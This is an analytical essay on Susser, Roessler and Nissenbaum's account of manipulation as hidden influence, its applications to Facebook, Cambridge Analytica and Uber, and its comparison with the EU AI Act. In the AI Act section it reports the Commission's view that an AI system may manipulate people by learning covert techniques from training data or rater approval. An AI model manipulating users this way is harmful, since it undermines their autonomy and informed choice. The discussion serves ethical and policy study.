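# Manipulation as Hidden Influence: Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's Account and Its Application to AI

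## How the 2019 papers define manipulation

The hidden-influence account defines manipulation as intentionally influencing someone's decision without their awareness, typically by exploiting a weakness in how they decide. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, philosophers who write about privacy and technology, developed the account in two 2019 papers. The March 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes their view as an "especially influential" version of the idea that manipulation is covert.

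Companies and political campaigns collect a great deal of data about people's habits, moods, incomes and interests, and whoever holds it can use it to steer those people. By 2018 critics had accused Facebook, Uber and the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica of manipulating people in this way. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum shared this concern but thought the critics had not made clear what manipulation is. Some critics even called the practices they objected to "persuasion", which makes the objection hard to state, since persuading people is usually fine.

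*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), published in the Georgetown Law Technology Review, gives the longer statement of the account and is called the Georgetown paper from here on. Susser and colleagues dated the draft 23 December 2018 and posted it online in January 2019. They then wrote a shorter version for policymakers, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), which Internet Policy Review published on 30 June 2019. A note in the shorter paper refers readers to the longer one for a fuller defence. The final Georgetown text also cites the shorter paper, because Susser and colleagues finished it after the shorter paper came out. The two papers' definitions of manipulation differ in ways that matter.

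### Persuasion, coercion and deception

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum argue that there are two broad ways to influence a decision. You can change the options a person has or how the person understands them. The running example in the Georgetown paper is a car dealership manager who wants her sales team to work longer hours. She might point out that shoppers stay out later in summer, so working late would bring in more commission. If the argument fails, she might offer overtime pay. The argument changes how her staff understand their options and the pay changes the options themselves, but the authors count both as persuasion. In each case she appeals openly to something her staff want, and they remain free to decide that the extra money is not worth the evenings.

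Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum use "persuasion" only in its narrow sense, often called rational persuasion. In the broad sense, pointing a gun at someone is persuasion too. Their general term is "influence", which covers both rational persuasion and manipulation.

If the overtime pay fails too, the manager can turn to coercion. She can threaten to fire anyone who goes home on time, or produce the gun. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum draw on Joel Rudinow, who wrote in 1978 of "irresistible incentives", and on Allen Wood, for whom coercing people means eliminating their acceptable alternatives. They treat the two descriptions as ways of making the same point. What counts as acceptable depends on circumstances. A salesman with another job lined up can ignore a threat of dismissal that would leave a colleague no real choice.

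Persuasion and coercion are close to moral opposites, but Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum emphasise that both leave a person's capacity to decide intact. A coerced person knows what is going on and can explain afterwards why they gave in. Coercion even depends on this awareness, since a threat has no force for someone who doesn't understand it. However extreme the pressure, the coerced person still makes the decision, and people do occasionally defy threats. The authors mention Germans who refused, under threat of death, to give up their Jewish neighbours to the Nazis.

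A manipulator interferes with the process by which the target makes up their mind, rather than convincing them or closing off their alternatives. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum say that, in hindsight, people feel used when they have been coerced and played when they have been manipulated.

Deception is the most familiar way of hiding an influence. Suppose the manager has no authority to carry out the dismissals she threatens, or her gun is a convincing fake. Her staff know that she is influencing them, but not how, because she has misled them about their options. So an influence can be hidden in the papers' sense even when its target knows about it, provided that the target misunderstands how it works.

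Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum treat deception as one form of manipulation among several, because a manipulator need not lie. People lean on irrelevant numbers, give too much weight to whatever comes easily to mind, and draw different conclusions from the same facts when the framing changes. Someone who knows this can steer them with carefully chosen true statements. A manipulator can also exploit emotions, for example by bringing up something their partner still feels guilty about to wear down their resolve in an unrelated argument.

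### Awareness rather than rationality

Many philosophers explain manipulation by its effect on reason. Wood, for instance, holds that it circumvents or subverts a person's rational decision-making. Susser and colleagues use much of Wood's vocabulary, but they disagree with Wood in a footnote, writing that the issue for them is "not rationality but awareness". On their view, irrational influence isn't always manipulation, and a manipulated person can still decide rationally. In an example from the Internet Policy Review paper, someone who wants their partner to clean the house pretends that a mother is about to visit. The partner's decision to clean is sensible given what they believe, but it is still the result of manipulation.

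Among rival theories, the Georgetown paper gives the most attention to one that Robert Noggle published in 1996. Noggle starts from the idea that beliefs should be true, desires should aim at things we have reason to want, and emotions should fit the situation. On his account, to manipulate someone is to move these "psychological levers" away from their ideal settings, for example by lying, tempting or provoking. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum find much to like in this theory but think it misses what is distinctive about manipulation, and they use two stories about martinis to argue the point.

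In the first example, you love martinis but shouldn't drink. Your friends know this, but they want to drink without feeling like lushes, so they parade the finest martinis in front of you until you have one. On Noggle's theory they have manipulated you, because they have given you a desire that you have no good reason to have. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum disagree. They say that your friends coerced you if you truly could not resist, and that otherwise you were simply moved by bad reasons. Either way, you knew what your friends were doing. You could weigh it, resent it or try to hold out against it, and even if you struggled and lost, you still made the choice.

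In the second story, different friends know that you love martinis and worry about your weight. They hear that you plan to spend the evening drinking, which you agree is a bad idea, so they share articles about the calories in alcohol on Facebook and Twitter, expecting you to see them. You do, and you stay sober. The articles may be entirely true, and by your own standards you have made a better decision than you otherwise would have. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum still think that your friends manipulated you, because they influenced your deliberation without your knowing it. If you later found out why the articles had appeared, you would feel that you had acted on someone else's reasons.

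The first story is meant to show that pushing people away from an ideal is not enough for manipulation, and the second that it is not necessary. But the stories differ in both the direction of the push and its openness, so we can vary one at a time to see which matters. If the well-meaning friends had handed you the articles and told you why, that would look like ordinary persuasion. If the tempting friends had secretly paid a waiter to keep carrying martinis past your table, that would look much more like manipulation than what they did in the original story. So openness seems to make a difference.

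The verdict on the first story is less secure than the verdict on the second. Susser and colleagues claim that friends who offer an irresistible martini have coerced you, but you can still order a soda, which is a perfectly acceptable option. The martini is therefore an irresistible incentive, in Rudinow's terms, but does not leave you without acceptable alternatives, in Wood's, although Susser and colleagues treat the two conditions as equivalent. They also take a drinker who struggles and gives in as the clearest illustration that open temptation leaves the choice with its target. Noggle has since drawn nearly the opposite lesson, in a 2025 theory summarised by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He counts giving in against one's better judgment as a kind of mistake, and holds that manipulative pressure works by inducing it. Someone who finds that theory attractive will not share Susser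 and colleagues' confidence about the first martini.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum argue that awareness matters because knowing about an influence changes its effect. Once you realise that someone is trying to get you to do something, you weigh that fact when deciding what to do, and it becomes part of how you explain your action to yourself. You can't do this with an influence you don't know about. They add that nobody decides free of outside influence, so a person can at most be part author of their own life, a phrase they take from Joseph Raz. In their view, manipulation takes away some of that authorship.

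Robert Goodin had already made "deceptive influence" central to a theory of political manipulation in 1980. Alan Ware argued a year later that the target of manipulation must either not know or not understand how the manipulator affects their choices. Susser and colleagues prefer "hidden" to Goodin's "deceptive" because true statements can also be used to manipulate people.

### Nudges, and what exactly has to be hidden

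Any theory of this kind has to deal with nudges. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the term for changes to the setting of a choice that predictably alter what people do, without forbidding any option or significantly changing economic incentives. They call that setting the choice architecture. Their standard example is a cafeteria that puts healthier food at eye level.

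Many nudges work through cognitive biases, which raises the question of whether they are manipulative. Susser and colleagues consider a nudge manipulative if it is hidden and exploits a vulnerability. They think that most of the nudges Thaler and Sunstein recommend are not hidden and do not exploit vulnerabilities. A nutrition label, for example, gives shoppers information they can use, and everybody understands why it is there. But they think Minnesota's message to its residents that 90% of them had already paid their taxes was plausibly manipulative, depending on how the state conveyed it. The figure was true, but the message's purpose may have been hidden.

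Sunstein's competing definition, in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015), is that an influence is manipulative to the extent that it "does not sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. He republished the essay in 2016 as a chapter of *The Ethics of Influence*, the book to which the Georgetown paper responds. In the book, Sunstein grants that manipulation is usually hidden but doubts that hiddenness can define it, because it is hard to say what would have to be out in the open. He asks whether governments that require frightening pictures on cigarette packs must also explain the psychological mechanisms that make the pictures effective to avoid manipulating smokers.

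If every unnoticed cause counted as hidden influence, manipulation would be everywhere, because nobody is fully aware of what moves them. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum reply that people manage perfectly well without full awareness because they can rely on certain assumptions. For example, a smoker who sees a diseased lung on a packet easily understands, at least roughly and without being taught psychology, that health officials want people to stop smoking and are using both information and disgust to get them to stop.

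If it came out that the alcohol lobby had paid officials to introduce the warnings, in the hope of driving people from smoking to drinking, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum say the influence would have been hidden in the relevant sense and the public would be right to feel manipulated. The picture and its effect on the smoker would be the same, but the smoker would be wrong about whose purpose the picture serves. To avoid manipulating people, then, an influencer must not undermine the ordinary assumptions they use to make sense of the influence, though they need not understand how it works.

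That is a workable answer to Sunstein, although the word "roughly" remains somewhat vague. Many people have a rough idea that advertisers track them but no idea what the advertisers know. We can't tell from the cigarette example whether their assumptions count as reliable.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum also object that how much engagement is "sufficient" is a question about values. Sunstein allows that the police might justifiably manipulate a kidnapper. Susser and colleagues argue that if bypassing the kidnapper's deliberation is justified, then the police engaged it as much as they ought to have, so by Sunstein's definition they did not manipulate anyone. This objection is weaker than it looks, because Sunstein explains in a note to the 2015 essay, using kidnappers as the example, that "sufficiently" concerns how much reflection is involved, not whether the influence is justified. The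 complaint that Sunstein never specifies how much reflection is required still holds, but Susser and colleagues never specify how rough a person's understanding may be, either.

### The conditions of the definition

The Georgetown paper uses these cases to define manipulation as "imposing a hidden or covert influence on another person's decision-making". The influence may act on beliefs, desires, emotions, habits or behaviour. It counts as hidden if the target is not consciously aware of it, or if it undermines normally reliable assumptions and so thwarts the target's ability to become aware of it. Only the second condition covers the fake gun and the bought cigarette warnings, because in both cases people know that someone is trying to influence them.

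The influence must also be hidden on purpose. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum observe that the word "manipulation" suggests a manipulator. People already expect some causes of their experience to lie outside their awareness, but they don't expect somebody to be deliberately meddling with their decisions. Bad lighting that happens to make a shopper impatient is therefore not manipulation.

Strictly speaking, these are the only requirements. Manipulators impose hidden influence by exploiting vulnerabilities, but this exploitation is not a further requirement. Targeting, or fitting an influence to the weaknesses of a particular person or group, makes matters worse because it makes the influence more likely to work. An untargeted hidden influence is still manipulation.

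Unlike some other theories, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account does not require that the target believe anything false, end up worse off, or act differently as a result. Goodin had required that the manipulated person act contrary to their "putative will", but for Susser and colleagues it is enough that someone interfered with the target's decision-making, even if the target would have done the same thing anyway.

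The Internet Policy Review paper adds to the definition. It defines manipulating people as influencing their decision-making intentionally and covertly, "by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". Read literally, this makes exploitation and targeting part of the definition, whereas the longer Georgetown paper calls exploitation a means of manipulation and targeting an aggravating factor. The difference over exploitation may be small. The Georgetown paper counts a lack of perfect information as a vulnerability, and anyone subject to a hidden influence lacks some information. If that lack is enough, hidden influence will nearly always exploit a vulnerability.

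The shorter paper also defines covertness more narrowly. The target must be unaware of the influence and unable to become aware of it easily, whereas the Georgetown paper requires only one of these conditions. So an influence that you overlook, but would spot after a moment's thought, is hidden by the Georgetown paper's definition but not by the shorter paper's.

The Internet Policy Review paper defines manipulation more strictly than the Georgetown paper, yet it judges the cafeteria more harshly. It calls putting healthy food at eye level "plausibly manipulative" because the arrangement is meant to work outside people's awareness and to use a bias. But the arrangement is the same for every customer, and a customer who wondered about it could probably work out its purpose. The Georgetown paper uses the cafeteria to illustrate how most nudges differ from manipulation, which is usually targeted.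 Part of the tension disappears if "targeting" in the stricter definition is read loosely, to mean aiming at a weakness that people share rather than tailoring an influence to an individual. The requirement that people could not easily become aware of the influence is harder to reconcile with the verdict.

In the shorter paper, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum also suggest that manipulation might come in degrees. We understand some attempts to influence us better than others, and perhaps the less we understand an attempt, the more manipulative it is. The Georgetown definition does not use this idea.

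### Manipulative practices

Even with a precise definition, manipulation is hard to detect because it is what Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, following Wood, call a "success concept", meaning that it occurs only if the influence actually affects the target's decision-making. They compare it to deceiving, which requires that somebody end up with a false belief, whereas lying can be established from the liar's actions alone. An investigator would therefore need to know both what the suspected manipulator intended and what went on in the minds of possibly millions of targets, and evidence about the targets' minds may be impossible to get.

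For this reason Susser and colleagues shift their attention from manipulation to manipulative practices, which they define as "strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation". Such practices typically are hidden, exploit vulnerabilities and are targeted. An investigator can examine whether the influencer tried to conceal what they were doing, whether they designed the influence to exploit a weakness, and how closely they fitted it to particular people, all without knowing what those people were thinking. A practice can be cause for concern on these grounds even if it does not succeed every time.

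The legal scholar Paul Ohm, who reviewed the draft for Jotwell in May 2019, urged the US Congress to prohibit manipulative practices alongside the deceptive and unfair ones that the Federal Trade Commission Act already covers. He conceded that requiring manipulation to be hidden "might not square with our linguistic intuitions", since people can feel manipulated by someone acting in plain sight. But he thought the narrower concept was worth having because it separates manipulation from other objectionable kinds of influence.

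The move to practices leaves it unclear how Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would treat a firm whose system reliably steers people in ways they cannot see, if nobody at the firm set out to hide the influence. The standard of what a reasonable person should expect is objective, so a company could violate it through carelessness. But manipulation itself requires that someone intended the influence to be hidden, and the authors tell investigators to ask whether the influencer was trying to conceal anything.

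The Internet Policy Review paper deals with the gap between trying and succeeding more briefly and less tidily. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum first say that "attempted covertness" is central to manipulation. A little later they say that, strictly speaking, a manipulator has succeeded only when the target is unaware of the influence. The two statements are compatible if the first is about the attempt and the second about the achievement. We can then call someone who constantly tempts people in plain view manipulative, meaning that they keep trying to manipulate, even if they never succeed. But it matters which statement one starts from. Suppose a shopper sees through a sales ploy and buys the thing anyway, for reasons of her own. The seller tried to conceal the influence, so the central feature is present. But the shopper was aware of it, so the seller did not succeed in manipulating her.

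## Platforms, personal data and the harm to autonomy

People manipulated one another long before the internet. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum argue that information technology adds to the problem because constant data collection exposes people's weaknesses, websites and apps can act on those weaknesses automatically, and people stop noticing the technology they use every day.

### Why information technology suits manipulation

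Joel Rudinow observed in 1978 that people hide their weaknesses, even from themselves, and that few would-be manipulators know enough people well enough to exploit those weaknesses. He therefore expected most manipulators to rely on deception instead. Susser and colleagues quote him in the Internet Policy Review paper and reply that technology has since removed these limits. Companies record what people buy, where they go and how long they look at a page. From these records they can infer a person's fears, debts or illnesses, as well as the biases that nearly everyone shares.

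Staying off social media offers little protection, because people also leave data behind by commuting and going to work. Cambridge Analytica obtained data about people simply because a Facebook friend of theirs took a quiz. In the Georgetown paper, Susser and colleagues point out that surveillance falls more heavily on many communities of colour in America, which gives manipulators more information to use.

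A website can change what it displays for each visitor, and an app can send a message when the user is most likely to give in, whereas a billboard shows the same picture to everyone who drives past. The legal scholar Karen Yeung calls this use of technology "hypernudging". Platforms also compare each user with millions of others, so they can detect dispositions that the user has never noticed. Another legal scholar, Ryan Calo, predicted that firms would increasingly be able to "create suckers, rather than waiting for one to be born".

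In his solo conference paper *Invisible Influence*, Susser (2019) asks what would happen if Thaler and Sunstein's cafeteria were laid out differently for each person who walked in. He calls such settings "adaptive choice architectures". He thought critics of AI had concentrated on the decisions algorithms make about people and had only begun to consider how algorithms influence people's own decisions. One of his examples, from work by Marijn Sax and colleagues, is Garmin's fitness app. When the app detected that a user had walked less than usual, it showed a graph of the decline beside a list of "10 Healthy Work Habits", one of which was an advertisement for a $40 sleep programme. The advertisement looked like health advice and appeared just after the user had seen evidence that they needed such advice.

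The argument about inattention draws on philosophers of technology. Martin Heidegger noted that someone hammering attends to the nail and thinks about the hammer only when it fails. Susser and colleagues say the same of phones and computers, which they compare to eyeglasses. Because people look through these devices rather than at them, influences that arrive through them are often already hidden.

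This argument is weaker than the other two. Someone absorbed in a film forgets the television but still knows that the advertisements are trying to sell something. Susser and colleagues also call digital platforms "intrusive" because notifications demand attention, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that platforms are invisible. Users usually can't see why a particular message has reached them at a particular moment, but that is due more to secrecy about data than to forgetting the phone.

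### Facebook, Cambridge Analytica and Uber

The Georgetown paper applies the idea of a manipulative practice to three companies, including Facebook. In May 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document about how advertisers could reach teenagers as young as 14 when they felt vulnerable. According to the newspaper, Facebook could work out from posts, pictures and online activity when young people felt "stressed", "useless" or "a failure". Facebook called the report misleading and said the research was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves, not to target advertisements.

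Susser and colleagues consider the practice in the leaked document "manipulative beyond any doubt". It exploits a vulnerability by design, it targets individuals, and few teenagers would know why they were seeing that advertisement at that moment. The only open question for them is whether Facebook did it. The verdict also helps with the problem of how rough a person's understanding may be. A teenager may well know that Facebook tracks its users, but Susser and colleagues evidently don't think that is enough if she doesn't know that an advertisement appeared because she was feeling worthless.

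Cambridge Analytica obtained its data through Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer at the University of Cambridge. A few hundred thousand American voters took Kogan's personality quiz on Facebook for a few dollars each. A feature that Facebook has since withdrawn also gave him access to their friends' accounts, possibly as many as 87 million in all. The firm's chief executive, Alexander Nix, boasted in 2016 that it could predict the personality of every adult in the United States and choose messages to match. Susser and colleagues judge this also to be manipulative, since voters were unlikely to know that anyone had tailored the advertisements to them, or how. They have no doubt in this case that the company engaged in the practice, but they call the extent of its effect a mystery.

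They are less cautious elsewhere in the paper, where they write that it "seems incontrovertible" that the efforts worked at some level. The evidence they cite doesn't establish this. Nix was selling the method, and the remark about targeting voters' "inner demons", which they present as the company's own account, came from the whistleblower Christopher Wylie. They also cite a 2017 experiment by Sandra Matz and colleagues, who found that advertisements matched to people's psychological profiles influenced clicks and "conversions". That makes the method plausible for advertising, but it doesn't show that Cambridge Analytica changed anyone's vote. Their verdict on the practice still holds, because a manipulative practice need not succeed every time.

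Uber treats its drivers as independent contractors, so it relies on its app to keep them on the road. Drivers earn more when cars are scarce and prices surge, while Uber does best with plenty of cars. Uber's "heat maps" show drivers where demand is high, but mix current demand with predictions. Susser and colleagues count this as clearly manipulative because it intentionally misleads drivers. Citing research by Calo and Alex Rosenblat, Susser adds that the maps originally gave the exact surge premium alongside the colours, but in October 2015 Uber removed the figures and kept the colours that drivers had learned to follow.

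Uber also queued a driver's next ride before the current one had ended, which made refusing slightly harder than accepting. Susser and colleagues do not think this is obviously manipulative. It exploits people's need for time to decide, but drivers probably understood what was happening and would have felt pressured rather than tricked.

Susser and colleagues are firmer about the messages Uber sent drivers who tried to log off, such as one telling a driver that she was $10 away from making $330. These messages exploit people's attachment to goals, even arbitrary ones, but Susser and colleagues conclude that they are not manipulative because they are neither hidden nor significantly targeted. They would judge the messages differently if Uber secretly timed them to a driver's bills.

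The conclusion about the messages is hard to reconcile with the shorter paper's suspicion of the cafeteria. The food and the message are both in plain view, and both rely on a well-known bias. The message is at least an open request for the driver to keep working.

Susser and colleagues also mention that Uber staff adopted female personas when writing to drivers, because research suggested that the mostly male drivers would respond better. They never return to this example. It looks like a clearer case of manipulation by their definition than the heat maps, since drivers were wrong about who was writing to them and Uber had chosen the persona for its effect on men.

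### The harm to autonomy

Susser and colleagues argue that the deeper harm of manipulative advertising is to autonomy, the capacity to make one's own choices. Calo focuses on the economic harm, which is that people buy things they don't need or pay too much. For him, the warning sign is that the firm's interests diverge from those of the customer it is influencing. Susser and colleagues accept that this harm is serious but regard it as a consequence of the harm to autonomy, since people who can govern themselves usually look after their own interests. A policy that protects only people's finances therefore leaves the underlying harm unaddressed.

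Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum describe two conditions for autonomy, competency and authenticity. Competency means having the cognitive, emotional and social abilities to think a choice through, form an intention and act on it. Authenticity means being able to reflect on one's values, desires and goals and endorse them as one's own. Autonomous people don't have to examine every decision, but they must be able to give a rough account of their reasons if asked. They also don't choose in isolation, since they learn how to make decisions from others.

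Hidden influence interferes with competency because the target deliberates about a situation they have misread. Susser and colleagues' clearest example is native advertising, which imitates the articles or posts around it. A reader who mistakes an advertisement for news trusts it as she would trust news. Hidden influence also interferes with authenticity, because the target can't reflect on or endorse a reason that she doesn't know is moving her. A doctor's contact details on a health website interfere with neither competency nor authenticity. But if a psychiatrist's advertisements went only to people suspected of having depression, at the hours when they were thought to feel worst, Susser and colleagues would condemn the tactic as manipulative.

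The part of this argument about competency is stronger for constant manipulation than for a single instance, because one disguised advertisement may spoil one decision without making anyone less able to decide. Michael Klenk and Jeff Hancock soon criticized the argument from autonomy more broadly.

If the harm is to the process of deciding, then manipulating people for their own good harms them too. Susser and colleagues describe someone who has struggled with a bad habit all their life and one day finds it gone. The person would be glad, but also confused and suspicious about the cause. A well-meaning manipulator likewise leaves the target healthier or richer but "opaque to himself". Susser and colleagues also quote the philosopher T.M. Scanlon, who wants to choose his own furniture and write his own lectures even though a decorator or a talented graduate student might do it better.

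Scanlon's remark supports the claim that choosing matters apart from the result. It doesn't show that secrecy is what spoils a choice, since he would presumably also object to a decorator who took over openly. The story about the habit does involve secrecy, but the person in it notices that something has changed. Most people whom advertisers steer will notice nothing, so their loss must lie in being wrong about why they acted, whether or not they ever find out, rather than in feeling confused.

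This emphasis on process also underlies the reply to the objection that some people would have done the same thing anyway. Suppose a teenager was going to buy a pair of trainers, and an advertisement timed to her low mood settles it. Susser and colleagues would say the advertiser manipulated her, because he interfered with how she made up her mind, and she would feel estranged from the choice if she knew. This applies only if the advertisement affected her thinking. If she scrolled past it and bought the trainers for her own reasons, the attempt to manipulate her failed.

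A harder objection is that social pressure shapes all choices. Girls who hear that women are "better suited" to other careers may never consider engineering. Susser and colleagues answer that online manipulation targets individuals using information about each of them, and that its beneficiaries are easy to identify. This distinguishes typical online manipulation from typical social pressure, but it relies on targeting, which the Georgetown definition does not require. Untargeted manipulation is therefore closer to ordinary social influence than they might like.

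Manipulation always carries a harm, but it is not always wrong. If someone's life is in immediate danger and manipulating them is the only way to save them, the benefit can outweigh the harm to their autonomy. Susser and colleagues expect such cases to be rare. They are more worried that manipulation might become a routine part of life.

They also think manipulation threatens democracy, because elections are supposed to record decisions that citizens have reached for themselves. They write that "autonomy is writ small what democracy is writ large". If hidden influence determined how a large number of people voted, the result would be a poorer record of their independent judgment even if the same candidate won. But this argument requires the influence to have affected many voters' thinking, and Susser and colleagues concede that it is unknown whether Cambridge Analytica's did.

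### Remedies

Susser and colleagues describe their proposals as moderate and say they chose a familiar liberal framework in the hope of affecting policy. They want governments to curtail digital surveillance, since manipulators can't exploit weaknesses they don't know about. They also want policymakers to be more suspicious of personalisation, which companies routinely give as their reason for collecting data. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, defended Facebook's business model in 2019 by saying people want relevant advertisements.

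The third proposal is to promote awareness, though Susser and colleagues doubt that privacy notices can do this, because a short notice leaves out what matters and a complete one overwhelms the reader. They argue that people need to know who is trying to influence them, how and why in order to neutralise manipulation. Researchers have since tested experimentally whether awareness helps. Finally, Susser and colleagues say regulators should consider context, because people tolerate more interference in shopping than in voting. In the Georgetown paper, they add that individuals can't defend themselves against influences they can't see, so efforts should begin by holding the few companies that control the tools to account.

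Susser goes further in his conference paper, arguing that organisations using adaptive choice architectures should disclose that they do so, what outcome they intend and how the system achieves it. He also thinks designers should sometimes interrupt a smooth experience to show users what is going on. Because companies have strong incentives to do otherwise, he argues that the law should require them to build systems that advance users' interests "beyond any doubt".

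### Comparison with the EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and so leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The distortion must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit weaknesses arising from a person's age, disability or particular social or economic circumstances, if they distort behaviour and cause significant harm or are likely to.

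The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission reads these provisions, although only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret them authoritatively. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026. The bans it added, on non-consensual sexual imagery and child sexual abuse material, apply from December 2026. According to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendments rolled back nothing already in force. The Commission's *AI Act* web page still lists manipulation and exploitation first among the banned practices.

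The AI Act comes closest to the hidden-influence account in its treatment of subliminal techniques. The European Commission describes these as inherently covert and says that the person remains unaware of the influence, how it works or its effects. But the Act's ban on manipulative techniques also covers cases in which people know that something is trying to influence them and still can't control or resist it. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would call that coercion, as they did with the irresistible martini.

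The law also depends less on intention than the hidden-influence account, which requires somebody to have meant the influence to be hidden. The Commission says that Article 5(1)(a) can apply even when no human intended manipulation, for instance because a system learned manipulative techniques from its training data or because those techniques earned higher ratings from the people training it. A provider can avoid the ban if the manipulative behaviour is merely incidental and it has taken appropriate precautions. Susser had noted a related difficulty in his conference paper, which is that large teams build these systems and perhaps no single member feels responsible for the effects.

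Articles 5(1)(a) and 5(1)(b) of the law treat vulnerability differently. The Commission says that manipulative techniques typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or circumstances, which is close to how Susser and colleagues use the term "vulnerability". Article 5(1)(b) is narrower. It could protect a teenager because of her age, or perhaps an Uber driver with unpaid bills because of his economic situation, but an adult who is merely having a bad day would have to rely on Article 5(1)(a).

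The Commission justifies both bans partly by the need to protect individual autonomy, in language similar to Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's. The similarity is not evidence that they influenced the Act, since European law had already banned subliminal techniques in audiovisual advertising in 2010, nine years before their papers came out.

The hidden-influence account and Article 5(1)(a) differ most in how they treat results. Under the account, a manipulator harms his target even if she ends up better off or would have made the same choice anyway. Article 5(1)(a) applies only if she makes a decision she would not otherwise have made and significant harm results or is reasonably likely to. Impaired decision-making presumably can't count as that harm, because the law already requires it separately. The European Commission favours a narrow reading of the bans because violations carry the Act's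 highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If an AI system showed a teenager an advertisement for trainers because she felt worthless, Susser and colleagues would call the practice manipulative whatever happened next. A regulator would have to ask whether the advertisement changed her decision, and would probably not regard an unnecessary pair of trainers as significant harm.

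## Objections about openness, autonomy and intention

Before Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum wrote their papers, several philosophers had described manipulation that was not hidden. Later critics argued that a manipulated person can remain autonomous, and that manipulation can be unintentional.

### Guilt trips and open temptation

In a 2014 example from Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a holiday in New York City, which her father, Mike, considers too dangerous. Over a weekend together, he keeps saying things like "If you go, your mother and I will be sick with fear!" He knows this will make her feel extremely guilty, and he thinks she should. Janice cancels the trip. Barnhill says Mike has manipulated her, although a guilt trip like this can be obvious to everyone involved.

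In Moti Gorin's nastier example from the same year, two colleagues are competing for a promotion, and one of them is a recovering alcoholic. The other drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk, and he does not hide what he is trying to do. After a stressful event she gives in and starts missing work, and he gets the promotion.

Susser and colleagues discuss both cases in the Georgetown paper, along with Robert Noggle's older example of Satan tempting Christ in the wilderness. They deny that any of them is manipulation, for the reason they gave about the martinis. On their account, Janice's father coerced her if she could not resist the guilt, and otherwise she was moved by bad reasons. Either way, she knew what he was doing, so the decision was still hers. In the shorter paper, they add that most apparent cases of open manipulation are probably failed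 attempts at the hidden kind. That may be true of many guilt trips, but Gorin's colleague never tries to hide anything, and Mike may be entirely sincere.

Everyone either can or can't resist an influence, so in one sense the two options cover every case, but the labels "coercion" and "persuasion" don't always fit. Calling the martini case coercion is a stretch, because the recovering alcoholic can always decline the drink, however hard she finds it. If she could have resisted, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would have to say that her colleague moved her with bad reasons, which they call persuasion in this case. But they also describe persuasion as the model of respectful influence, and trying to revive someone's addiction is not respectful.

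So some influence seems to be open and resistible without being persuasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether everything between coercion and rational persuasion is manipulation, and Susser and colleagues' account requires that it not be. They already relied on this when they said that Uber's drivers probably felt pressured rather than tricked by the automatic queue of rides. They could say the same about Janice and the recovering alcoholic, and add that pressure and temptation can be as wrong as manipulation. This is a better reply than the one they gave, but many people would readily call both Mike and the colleague manipulative.

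Michael Klenk (2021), in *(Online) Manipulation*, calls the claim that manipulation must be hidden the "covertness thesis" and adds digital counterexamples. In one, Zaire, who works in online marketing and is an expert on behavioural targeting, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She has no plans for children, knows exactly why the advertisements are appearing and does her best to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision anyway. In another, Marianne, a moderate Republican, knows that the radicals she follows on Twitter want to make her angry, and they still succeed.

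Susser and colleagues can't easily defend the covertness thesis by saying that something is hidden from Zaire after all, because she doesn't notice the advertisements changing her mind. They told Sunstein that smokers need only a rough idea of why a picture is on the packet and how it works, and Zaire understands the advertisements far better than that. Unlike the teenagers in the Facebook case, she also knows why she is seeing this advertisement now. So on the hidden-influence account, nobody has manipulated her. Klenk finds it especially pernicious that the advertisements work even though she sees through them, but one can agree with him and still doubt that "manipulation" is the right word.

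Klenk also borrows a less convincing wartime example from Vladimir Krstić and Chantelle Saville. Japanese propagandists promise to treat black American soldiers well if they defect. The black soldiers don't believe the promise, and the Japanese know they don't. The real aim is to make the Americans distrust one another, and the plan works when the army withdraws its black units. Klenk says the Japanese deceived nobody. But the plan depends on white soldiers not knowing what the black soldiers know, and the promise looks like an offer to one group when its purpose is to unsettle another. That seems hidden enough for the Georgetown definition, which includes influences that undermine people's normal assumptions.

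### What happens when the target notices

Klenk's main argument, which doesn't depend on examples of this kind, is that whether someone manipulates should depend on what they do, not on how alert or lucky their target is. If manipulation must be hidden, a target who notices the influence isn't manipulated. Suppose a car salesman appeals to a customer's pride by asking what his colleagues would think if they saw him in that car. If the customer sees through the pitch, then on this view there was no manipulation, although the salesman did exactly what he would have done to a more gullible customer.

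He also concludes that if targets can prevent manipulation by noticing it, they may have a duty to do so, which would make them partly to blame when they fail. He adds that governments that accept the covertness thesis will be tempted to educate the public rather than regulate manipulators, because education is politically easier.

The first complaint is not very damaging. Someone who lies has still lied even if nobody believes them. Susser and colleagues can likewise say that the salesman engages in a manipulative practice when he should expect his pitch to work, even though this customer sees through it.

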